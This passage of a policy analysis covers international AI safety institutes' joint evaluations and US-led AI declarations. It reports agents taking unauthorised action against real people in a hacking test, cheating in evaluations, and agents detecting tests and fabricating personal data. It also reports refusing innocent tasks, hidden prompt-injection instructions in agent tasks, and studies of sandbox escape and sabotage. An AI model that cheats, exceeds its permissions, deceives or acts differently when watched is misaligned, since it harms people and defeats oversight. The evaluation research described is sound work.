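The evaluators then decide what to measure, since "is this model safe?" is too vague to test. *Best Practice* (2026), which the Network issued under its new initials, NAAIMES, advises them to define the ability precisely, pick tasks that measure it, and settle the prompts and scoring before testing. They also have to try different prompts to find the full extent of the model's ability, a step called capability elicitation, because a dangerous model can look harmless if it is prompted badly.

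The test should run in a sealed environment, particularly if the model is an agent. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By October it could resume most of its work.

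Scoring thousands of answers by hand would take too long, so another AI model often scores them and people check its work. They also read records of what the tested model did, because cheating can raise a score and a broken tool can lower it. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

Finally, the institute writes a report. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute wants evaluators to publish enough for readers to understand and trust the results, but accepts that they should withhold details that would help an attacker. In Britain, the developer still decides whether to go ahead with a release after a bad result.

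A second institute can catch the first one's mistakes, supply native speakers of other languages and take on part of the work. It may also gain access to models that its partner has arranged to test. The Network's exercises provided good evidence of the first three benefits but little of the fourth, because they mostly used models that anyone could download.

### The Network's first two years

The United States hosted the founding meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. Delegates promised $11 million for research on safeguards against fraud and non-consensual deepfakes, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. Their first areas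 of work were fake content, the testing of AI systems, and risk assessment for advanced models.

According to a presentation by Korean AISI, the Network's members did not settle on a chair between the Paris summit in February 2025 and July. Their engineers still finished an exercise on AI agents that July. This supports the view that technical cooperation can continue when governments are distracted.

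At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network dropped "safety" from its name and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement and did not mention American policy.

In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions from San Diego in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test, report how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. The open questions include how to test a whole AI product as opposed to the model inside it, and whether every test should start from a "risk model", an account of how the ability being tested could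 lead to real harm.

British and American officials described this work differently. The British spoke of trust in AI and its wider use. CAISI belongs to NIST, the US Commerce Department's standards agency, whose *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The two governments still endorsed the same technical list, so engineers can agree on method even when their governments have different goals.

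The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, as it completed its first best-practice document. Singapore, Canada and France each published a paper on one of the open questions from February, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute advised evaluators with little money to ask first which decision a test could change, then start with a cheap version of the test.

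### Why India and the Gulf states are outside

In its public statements, the Network lists its members but does not explain how it chose them. India is probably absent partly because it announced its own institute in January 2025, two months after the Network was founded. But the Network has added no members since then, even though it planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026. It is unclear whether India or any Gulf state has asked to join.

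India was absent from the joint exercises, even though they included Telugu and Hindi and the AI judges made some of their worst mistakes in both languages. An Indian institute would have had good reason to investigate these errors. The Gulf states mainly miss out on practice in testing models, since G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute build models in the United Arab Emirates, whose government has no part in the Network's tests.

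Outsiders can still work with individual members. UK AISI issued a joint statement with Germany on AI safety and security in June 2026, although Germany is represented in the Network only through the EU. The rules that Network members have published would not prevent a similar arrangement with India or the UAE.

### Three joint exercises

The Network had published three joint exercises by October 2026, all from its first year. The last had two separate parts.

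| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks | Members that ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | Three public tests, including school mathematics and reading | US, UK, Singapore |
| Languages and cybersecurity, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in the language part | 10 | More than 6,000 newly translated prompts, plus hacking tests | Singapore, Japan, Australia, UK |
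| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Two main models, names withheld | 9 | 156 per language | Singapore, France, South Korea |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two open models, names withheld | Not a language comparison | 119 hacking tasks | UK, EU, Australia |

The pilot used old, easy tests because it was meant to check whether three institutes would get the same answer. On school mathematics, Singapore initially measured 89.9 per cent accuracy and the United States 96.4 per cent, although both had given the model the same worked examples. After exchanging code and reading each other's records, the engineers found that their programs extracted the final answer differently and allowed the model different lengths of reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation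 Models*.

On a reading test, the gap arose instead because the American team spent more time refining its instructions and had the model reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 per cent in the American team's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. None of these figures was a mistake, but a government that saw only one of them could badly misjudge the model. The gap is a strong reason to publish the instructions along with the score.

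#### Do safeguards work in other languages?

Developers mostly train and test safeguards in English. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which checked whether these safeguards also work in nine other languages, including French and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the language part. The team gave two models up to 699 prompts in each language, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules). An AI judge marked each answer as acceptable or not, and native speakers then marked it again.

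Across the languages, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in other languages were usually a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in some other languages. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably.

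The AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, so the problem was not confined to languages with little training data. Often the tested model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge passed the answer because of the warning. For example, one prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model explained what the sample would need and advised consulting a lawyer. The judge passed this answer, but the human reviewer considered it an encouragement to go ahead.

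Translation also changed what some prompts tested. Canada's reviewers, who judged Cantonese answers for people living in Canada, found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer described an offence, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. Vij and colleagues therefore recommend adapting prompts to local law and culture. They also recommend running each test several times; most of their own results came from a single run.

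#### Testing agents

The third exercise tested whether models behave safely when they can take actions. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent, but a file or website the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send out private data or money. A third group was vague or risky, and a careful agent would have asked a question before acting. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at stake.

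The better model passed an average of about 46 per cent of tasks and the other about 23 per cent. These rates were far below those for conversation in February, but they measure more than safety, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or, on some tasks, if it could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of innocent tasks. A more capable model might therefore score better without being more cautious.

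The judges also did worse. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Both were usually too lenient. A few agents detected that they were in a simulation, and one produced false personal data while advising the user to be responsible with such exercises. Evaluators can't assume that an agent that has detected a test will act the same way outside it.

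Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which three institutes tested two models on 119 hacking tasks under different settings. Removing one of the models' tools or changing their instructions made no significant difference. The choice of test affected the results most, but chance also played a part. On about half the tasks in the easier test, the models succeeded in some of their ten attempts and failed in others. Five attempts gave nearly as much certainty as ten, but the fraud and data-leak results mostly came from a single run, which casts some doubt on them.

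In the 2025 joint exercise, giving the models more than about a million tokens added almost nothing, because they used the extra length unproductively. A year later, UK AISI was advising evaluators to use large token budgets because newer models did more with them. In July 2026 it allowed up to 100 million tokens in a network attack test, forty times the standard limit in the 2025 exercise. An institute that had adopted the 2025 figure as a fixed rule would by now be underestimating what the models can do.

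### Which members learned to run tests

A member can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each of the ten members did in all three exercises. Singapore and Britain led part of every exercise and ran models each time. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and set the scoring rules.

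The number of members that ran models rose from three in the pilot to four in February 2025 and six that July. In February, France, South Korea and the EU had contributed only translations, test material, analysis or comments, but in July they ran their own tests. France tried simpler instructions for the AI judge, and South Korea compared models of different sizes. This shift between February and July is some of the best evidence that the Network changes behaviour.

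The evidence is limited because the leaders assigned some of the work, so an institute may have had a skill before it was asked to use it. The published reports may also leave out part of what the smaller teams did, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. The United States is harder to credit with any change because, although it led the pilot, it only commented on the cybersecurity analysis in February and did not take part in July.

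American methods were still in use in July. One of the two sets of tasks in the hacking tests used code that CAISI had written and that anyone could download. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, the software on which the institutes ran most of their tests, are also free to use. A country can therefore adopt an American or British method without a partnership, although working with the engineers who wrote it probably makes this easier.

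### Britain and the United States

The British and American institutes, the closest pair in the Network, agreed to work together seven months before the Network existed. The two countries' technology ministers signed a memorandum in April 2024, and Shepardson reported for Reuters that the institutes planned to run at least one joint test of a publicly available model, share information about risks, and consider exchanging staff. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* adds that they would share access to models, which could matter a great deal to an institute without legal powers.

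The US and UK institutes did more than their memorandum required. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before each model's release, and published the results in November and December 2024 respectively.

UK AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, two months before the memorandum, so it did not learn the practice from the partnership. The partnership may have given the British better access or a useful second opinion, but neither institute has published an example of a British test that changed because of American advice. The British institute could equally have influenced the American one, since it was the more established of the two when they signed.

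The next joint test on UK AISI's list of publications came nineteen months after the o1 report. By then, the American institute had become CAISI and been told to focus on security and voluntary standards. The two institutes may have cooperated privately in between, but they no longer published joint tests of new American models. UK AISI continued to publish its own tests, including those of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026.

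In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and a few days before the company planned to publish its weights. The timing was useful because defenders learned what attackers would soon be able to download.

The institutes first tested whether Kimi K3 could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never gained full control of the software, while the strongest models did so on about half of the tasks. The institutes then tested it on a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average,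 compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The network had no active defenders and was built with a route for the attacker, so a real company would usually be a harder target. The institutes still concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended businesses on its own if someone gave it initial access.

Joint testing of named models continued after the change to CAISI, but the published tests moved from unreleased American models to a Chinese one. This fits CAISI's interest in countering authoritarian influence. It also makes the tests less useful as a check on American developers, whose models Britain mostly uses. The 2024 tests gave a foreign government an early look at American products, whereas the 2026 test examined a product already on sale, and the two governments had an obvious common interest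 in its result.

### Japan's institute

Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body, and has no power to make a developer hand over a model. It appears to have contributed fewer people to the exercises than its British and Singaporean partners. The February 2025 report lists five Japanese contributors and the July report lists three, while each lists twelve from Singapore. These counts are only a rough guide to the institute's size, since other staff may not have taken part.

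Japan helped lead the second exercise, according to International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025). It translated test material and repeated the Japanese part on its own computers, using the same settings as Singapore, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results. The exercise also used 48 prompts on private and sensitive information from AnswerCarefully, a collection by Japan's National Institute of Informatics. A Japanese method, not an American one, thus spread to the other members, including the United States' closest allies.

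Japan took a smaller role in July. It translated tasks and checked the scoring of English and Japanese answers, but the report records no tests that Japan ran. France and South Korea took larger roles at the same time, so the Network did not build every member's practical experience equally.

In the February exercise, the AI judge made more errors in Japanese than in any other language, which gave Japan an unusually strong reason to keep human reviewers. If Japan's institute had since changed its instructions to evaluators because of that result, that would be good evidence that it learned from the exercise. Its first guides to evaluation and adversarial testing date from September 2024, before the Network began, so the Network cannot have prompted them.

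### What members changed at home

The clearest changes are in how members test together. After the February exercise, they used two AI judges instead of one and recorded more about the quality of each answer. They also kept the judges' marks on a separate sheet so they would not influence the human reviewers. Seah and colleagues attribute these changes to lessons and feedback from the previous round.

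The 2026 guidance includes some of these lessons. NAAIMES tells evaluators to check an AI judge against human opinion on a representative sample, and to record each change they make to a test. The guidance also covers issues the pilot exposed, such as how far evaluators should adapt their instructions to each model. But it draws heavily on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, so the joint exercises were only one of its sources.

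The Network's use of that draft is the best evidence that an American institution has shaped its partners' safety practice. NIST says the February 2026 consensus reflects many of CAISI's efforts. NIST has an interest in claiming influence, but the Network's guidance supports the claim by repeatedly citing the American draft. The draft is voluntary and technical, and it came from the administration whose officials reject global AI governance. Washington can evidently discourage safety laws abroad and still help other governments measure AI models well.

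Members have also begun to circulate the guidance. Australia put it on a government website in July 2026, and the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) recommends it to organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. Canada, France, Singapore and the EU have contributed related advice. These are changes in published documents, and it will take longer to see whether evaluators follow the advice.

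Evidence is missing on whether governments require suppliers to follow the Network's guidance when they test a model. None of the Network's statements mentions a contract with this requirement. If a health ministry, for example, adopted one, it would probably do more to spread the guidance than another announcement. The guidance doesn't explain how to interpret results, so a purchasing official would still have to decide what score is good enough.

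UK AISI made the largest recent change to its own testing because its agents had acted against real people, not because of joint exercises. It restricted internet access and introduced live monitoring, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An accident like this can change an institute's practice within weeks. Joint testing has produced smaller improvements over a year or more, but it has spread them among several countries.

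### Before and after the new name

Members of the Network published three joint exercises in the thirteen months before it dropped the word "safety" in December 2025, and had not published another by October 2026. The papers by Vij and Seah appeared in January 2026, but they describe tests from 2025. This drop in activity is consistent with the change having weakened the Network's work.

Changes in American priorities and the months without a chair are more plausible causes than the renaming. The last exercise came out in July 2025, five months before the San Diego meeting. The United States had stopped running tests in the exercises by February 2025, when its institute still had "safety" in its title. The renaming looks like a late acknowledgement of a shift that had already begun.

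The subject matter did become narrower. In 2025 the members tested whether safeguards hold and how agents behave. The 2026 guidance covers automated tests of what a model can do. It excludes both of the 2025 subjects, along with tests of how a model is inclined to act and studies of how much it helps a person carry out a task, such as making a weapon. These omissions matter because a model's abilities are only part of the danger. One model that can write malware may refuse to, while another may start without being asked.

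Part of this has a more innocent explanation. Automated tests of ability are cheap and relatively simple, and the guidance is for new evaluators, who will probably begin with them. The Network says it may cover the other subjects later and will focus particularly on agents next.

UK AISI dropped some subjects in 2025, such as bias, but has otherwise kept its own work broad. In 2026 it published studies of whether agents can escape from sealed environments and whether models would sabotage safety research. In September it found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Members that depend on the Network for testing experience have had fewer chances to gain it since July 2025. Canada and Kenya, in particular, have had no further published exercise in which they could run a model for the first time.

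## What the joint declarations commit their signatories to

The Network of AI safety institutes grew out of a declaration made in Seoul in May 2024, in which the leaders of ten countries and the EU said they wanted their safety institutes to cooperate. The institutes held their first meeting six months later. Governments have since signed many more joint texts on AI, several at the invitation of the United States. Some of these texts have led to real work, but others have produced little so far.

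Twelve texts matter most for the United States and its partners. Four come from the summits at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Two are the Technology Prosperity Deals with Britain and Japan, and three belong to Pax Silica. The last three are the main American statements on AI with India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

None of the twelve is a treaty. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called the Pax Silica Declaration non-binding two days after the signing. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026) reports that the European Commission also called it non-binding when the EU joined. The British deal, reproduced in full in The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, creates no legal obligations and does not commit either side to spend money. A government that breaks these promises faces no legal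 penalty, though it may suffer politically.

### Coding the promises

The table below covers promises about testing models, reporting incidents, protecting technology from theft, and limiting regulation. "Commits" means that the signatories say they will do, or intend to do, something specific. Intentions count because diplomats almost always write these texts as statements of intent. "Endorses" means that the signatories approve of the aim or leave the action to others, such as companies. "Silent" means that the subject is missing or appears only in general words such as "trusted" and "secure".

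One clause of the AI Opportunity Statement shows why a word search would not be enough. In the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan), the signatories "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" that helps builders, start-ups and others "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". Here "test" refers to companies trying out their products. Nobody is required to check whether a model is dangerous, so the statement counts as silent on testing. On regulation, it counts as "commits" because the signatories name a kind of law that they themselves will promote.

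No signatory of the statement promised to repeal a law or to refrain from passing one, and a government could introduce mandatory testing and argue that public trust is good for growth. The commitment is therefore weaker than some descriptions of it. For example, MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as favouring pro-growth policies over strict regulations.

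| Text | Testing models | Reporting incidents | Protecting technology | Limiting regulation | Signatories among the US and its six partners | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Commits | Silent | Silent | Endorses | US, UK, Japan, India, Saudi Arabia, UAE | More summits; a scientific report |
| Seoul Declaration and statement of intent, May 2024 | Commits | Endorses | Silent | Silent | US, UK, Japan | The Network |
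| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Japan, India, UAE | A fund for public-interest AI |
| US–India leaders' statement, February 2025 | Silent | Silent | Commits | Commits | US, India | A technology initiative; an industry roadmap |
| US–UAE framework, May 2025 | Silent | Silent | Commits | Silent | US, UAE | Talks between officials |
| UK Technology Prosperity Deal, September 2025 | Commits | Silent | Commits | Commits | US, UK | Ministerial working group (planned) |
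| Japan Technology Prosperity Deal, October 2025 | Commits | Silent | Commits | Endorses | US, Japan | Existing partnership between institutes |
| US–Saudi AI memorandum, November 2025 | Silent | Silent | Commits | Silent | US, Saudi Arabia | None announced |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | Silent | Silent | Endorses | Silent | US, UK, Japan; later Qatar, UAE, India | Summits |
| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Endorses | Silent | Silent | Endorses | US, UK, Japan, India; Gulf states unconfirmed | Voluntary platforms |
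| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Commits | US, Japan, Qatar, UAE; UK and India probable | None named |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Silent | Silent | Commits | Commits | US, UK, Japan, India, Qatar, UAE | Five working groups (proposed) |

The entries for Japan's deal and the two Gulf agreements follow White House summaries, which may leave out clauses in the full texts.

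### Where testing survived

Only four of the twelve texts commit governments to work on testing. At Bletchley, governments agreed to a shared agenda that included tools for safety testing and stronger public expertise. At Seoul, they supported the creation of safety institutes and cooperation among them. The other two texts are the deals with Britain and Japan, both of which already had safety institutes.

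Under the British memorandum, CAISI and UK AISI will work towards best practices for measuring AI models, try to understand the abilities of the most advanced ones, and exchange staff. They do not promise to test any particular model or to test models before release. This makes the memorandum vaguer than the institutes' April 2024 agreement, in which they planned at least one joint test.

The White House presented this cooperation as a change of direction. *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* says the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership between the institutes, although the memorandum itself mentions only advancing it. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* uses similar language about Japan's institute and gives the new focus as "metrology and standards innovation" (metrology is the science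 of measurement). This fits the Network's later move towards measuring what models can do and away from testing their safeguards.

The public versions of the American agreements with India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia cover protection of the technology but not testing. This may be because the US government worries more about leaks from these three countries than from Britain or Japan, or because the three had little to offer in testing. India had only just announced its institute, and the Gulf states were outside the Network.

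Incident reporting is almost absent from the declarations. The Seoul statement of intent lists monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps governments might take, but the idea does not appear in any of the later texts. If a model running in an Abu Dhabi data centre attacked a hospital's computers in Mumbai, nothing in these texts would oblige Emirati officials to inform their Indian counterparts.

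Protection against theft shows the opposite trend. It is missing from the first three summit texts, but every bilateral American agreement in the table commits the partner to it. The Pax Silica coalition endorsed protection in December 2025 and committed to it eleven months later.

### Pax Silica's first declaration

Pax Silica began with a meeting in Washington on 12 December 2025. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding text, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). In the declaration, which is about supply chains, signatories agree to cooperate on everything from mining and energy to chips, data centres and software, to reduce "excessive dependencies", and to act against dumping and overcapacity. They also promise to try to give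 trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

The declaration mentions frontier models once, in a list of industries that also includes logistics and minerals refining, and does not mention AI regulation. In its strongest sentence on protecting technology, signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own policies. It does not call for any new policy, so it counts only as "endorses".

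Qatar and the UAE became the eighth and ninth signatories in January 2026, as the Hudson Institute noted, and India followed in February. Finland and Sweden had joined by June. That month's summit in Washington brought in Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*.

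Published counts of Pax Silica's members differ. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) counted 22 during the June summit, and Open Magazine counted 24. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August. Bean also counted 25, made up of 24 countries and the EU, but then added Taiwan.

All members of the organisation sign the same general declaration, and Washington then negotiates separate arrangements with each partner. Bean considers this flexible because each country can contribute what it does best, such as minerals, chip manufacturing or talent. This structure also means that a partner's real obligations may be in a bilateral agreement that the other members have not seen.

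### The AI Opportunity Statement

The June 2026 statement is separate from the Pax Silica Declaration, and countries can sign it without joining the coalition. The first of its three priorities is a promise of pro-growth regulation.

The second priority is cooperation on supply. Signatories plan joint research to expand reliable energy infrastructure, produce critical minerals, make use of skilled workforces and develop trusted chip industries. They will also look into jointly exporting AI packages to other countries. For example, an Indian software company and a Japanese chip supplier might join an American cloud provider in bidding to build a government AI service in Kenya.

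The third is private investment. Governments hope to build data centres, to widen access to computing power, to make it easier for venture capital to cross borders, and to support new models, "including both open and closed-source models". The statement contains nothing about testing models before release, though a sentence on this would have been most useful here because anyone can download an open-source model.

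### What governments agreed in San Francisco

The third Pax Silica text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, is more detailed. Ten governments signed it on 15 November 2026, at a retreat that Helberg convened. They were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the UAE.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration describes two kinds of assets members should protect. The first is sensitive technology, which includes goods, software, materials, manufacturing methods and knowledge. A technology qualifies if a hostile actor who stole or acquired it could gain a significant military or intelligence advantage, create undue economic leverage or endanger national or economic security. The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks, communications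 systems and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The danger to this infrastructure is disruption, hostile control or exposure of data.

These definitions probably cover model weights, which are software that a rival could steal for military gain, but they do not cover a model that causes harm while its rightful owner is running it. The declaration treats theft, sabotage and foreign control as the dangers, which is consistent with the two earlier Pax Silica texts.

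Signatories promise to step up their efforts to protect sensitive AI technology from hostile actors, in the clause that 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, quoted in Korean. They also call for stronger enforcement of their national rules, and they propose five working groups:

- *Pro-innovation policy frameworks.* This group could take up the regulatory promise of the June statement.
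- *Adoption across key economic sectors.* Members would coordinate on getting advanced AI into use.
- *Supply chain cooperation.* The group would cover the whole range of products behind advanced AI.
- *Safe harbours and supply chain security hubs.* These would be protected places for investment and supply.
- *Security and resilience.* This is the group most likely to discuss the models themselves.

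The declaration calls the technology these groups will deal with "Super Intelligence", or SI, but contains no commitment to test such systems. The fifth group could still add such a commitment, because its title is broad enough to include a model that attacks computer networks on its own. The group's first agenda would show whether members read "security" that broadly or limit it to theft and sabotage.

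Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that the text does not create tariffs, trade bans or treaty-like obligations, so its effect depends on later decisions. Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Commission were due to sign the following week, according to Open Magazine. Nine days after the ceremony, Chinese state media still counted ten participants.

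### China's objections

China's foreign ministry responded that AI is a common asset of humanity, and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form exclusive blocs around it. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, described AI as a global industry that relies on shared software, factories in several countries and varied markets. It predicted that excluding China would raise costs, slow development and deprive foreign companies of Chinese customers. A shorter article in the same newspaper, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, called the group an "exclusive small circle".

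The economic part of this criticism is reasonable. Duplicating Chinese suppliers of minerals and components will cost money, which Pax Silica's members accept in return for security. The complaint that the coalition is a small circle is less convincing, since it grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months and admitted Kazakhstan, which is on good terms with Beijing. It mainly excludes China, and would also exclude countries that want to work with both sides if Washington sends the letter it drafted in August.

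The newspaper also argued that the declaration is feeble, quoting Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which described Pax Silica as principles "still without an implementation mechanism". Elcano published that description in January, ten months before governments proposed the working groups, but it will remain fair until the groups start work.

Some European objections resemble the Chinese ones. According to Tao's article in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, French critics called Pax Silica an attempt to "colonize Europe", and a Shanghai professor warned there that members could be pressured to buy more American technology. The Chinese articles present AI governance as a challenge for all humanity, but Beijing's complaint is about who belongs to the group, and the articles do not criticise the San Francisco text for leaving out safety tests.

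### Japan, Britain and the Gulf

Japan has signed all the multilateral texts in the table. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms that Japan was one of the 35 countries and regions that backed the AI Opportunity Statement. Japan and the United States also agreed on the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* just before the first such summit, calling economic cooperation an "indispensable part" of their alliance. The Japanese government evidently saw no conflict between these texts and the Paris declaration on model testing, which it signed in November 2026.

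Britain has a similar record, except that it refused to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025. It probably signed the AI Opportunity Statement. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reported that every member of Pax Silica signed, which would include Britain and India. But the article also gives Pax Silica 35 members, so it may have confused the coalition with the list of signatories.

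The Gulf states differ in which texts they have signed. The UAE has signed both kinds of text. It supported the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement and the 2025 Paris statement, and later signed all three Pax Silica texts.

Qatar signed all three Pax Silica texts without having signed the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul texts, so it made commitments about protecting technology without having made any about testing it. Bahrain signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June but had not joined the coalition.

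Unlike Qatar, Saudi Arabia signed the Bletchley Declaration and the ministers' statement at Seoul, but it is not a named member of Pax Silica and did not sign in San Francisco. The Saudi company Humain still received American chips, under licences and a bilateral memorandum on AI. Joining Pax Silica is therefore not a condition for buying chips, and Washington can ask for security measures through other channels.

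### What India signed and what it wanted

India has signed some texts that treat China as a partner in AI governance and others that most observers see as directed against China. It supported the Bletchley Declaration alongside China in 2023 and co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025. Two days after the Paris summit ended, Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed on a technology programme with President Trump in Washington.

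According to ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, the Trump–Modi statement introduced successors to an earlier bilateral technology initiative, the main one being TRUST. The leaders asked companies to draw up a roadmap for building American AI infrastructure in India, and India hoped to gain data centres, processors and help with AI applications. In return, the two governments would work to protect the technology and reduce regulatory barriers. The statement combined the two American priorities that later appeared in the Pax Silica texts, and it left out model testing.

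At its own summit a year later, India put its preferences first. The New Delhi declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. It supports voluntary platforms through which countries can share tools, scientific work and successful applications, and it emphasizes training. Bean cites its call for more coding and engineering skills in the Global South. One of the platforms, the Trusted AI Commons, is meant to collect benchmarks and other technical resources for securing AI systems. The Commons does not commit signatories to testing models, but it could help a government that wants to.

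At the summit, AI developers also promised to evaluate their models in more languages and local settings. This is close to the Indian version of model testing that Acharya's theory of norm localisation would predict. The promise is voluntary, and it reflects an Indian priority more than an American one.

India signed the Pax Silica Declaration on the last day of the summit, after negotiating a separate declaration there that China also signed. The American ambassador, Sergio Gor, said the two countries would "build together, not just buy from one another", Open Magazine reported. He also wanted "free nations" to control critical technologies, a goal that is harder to reconcile with India's habit of avoiding blocs.

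India gave up little by signing. The declaration calls for cooperation on investment security and the protection of technology, and India can decide what that means under its own laws. India already belonged to the favoured group in American export law, so it did not need the coalition to get chips. It was more likely looking for investment, a role in manufacturing and influence over standards. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, attended the June summit in Washington, where officials and companies discussed such projects.

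The San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to somewhat more. India now accepts a shared definition of sensitive technology and says it wants stronger enforcement of its own protections. If the working groups turn this into common rules, Indian companies might have to screen foreign investors or restrict certain exports. No comparable process would lead India to test models, so any action on testing will probably come from its domestic policy or its own summit.

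India's strategy is common among middle powers. Science and Technology Daily cited a September 2026 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that found many of them join everything instead of choosing sides. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a government shares a text's aims. The pattern also suggests that non-binding wording is part of the attraction, since India could not have joined binding arrangements with both Washington and Beijing so easily.

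### Promises that led to something

The Seoul statement of intent has the best record, because it led to the Network and its three joint exercises. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the Network's purpose as building "the scientific basis for safe, secure, and trustworthy AI innovation". Kenya was the only one of the Network's ten members that had not signed the statement of intent. India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE had signed only the broader ministerial statement. The signatories of the statement of intent were probably the governments the organisers considered close partners, but the list also became the starting point for deciding who would take part in the work.

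The Bletchley summit led to an international scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A weak statement can still lead to a new organisation when donors will fund it. The Paris statement contains no commitment on any of the four subjects, but it accompanied the launch of Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI with an initial $400 million.

The British Technology Prosperity Deal has done less well. Ministers were supposed to form a working group within six months and review progress within a year, but both periods start only when the memorandum becomes operative, which depends on progress in the trade talks. Neither deadline therefore applies while the deal is stalled. UK AISI and CAISI still tested Kimi K3 together while the deal was on hold, so their cooperation apparently did not need the memorandum.

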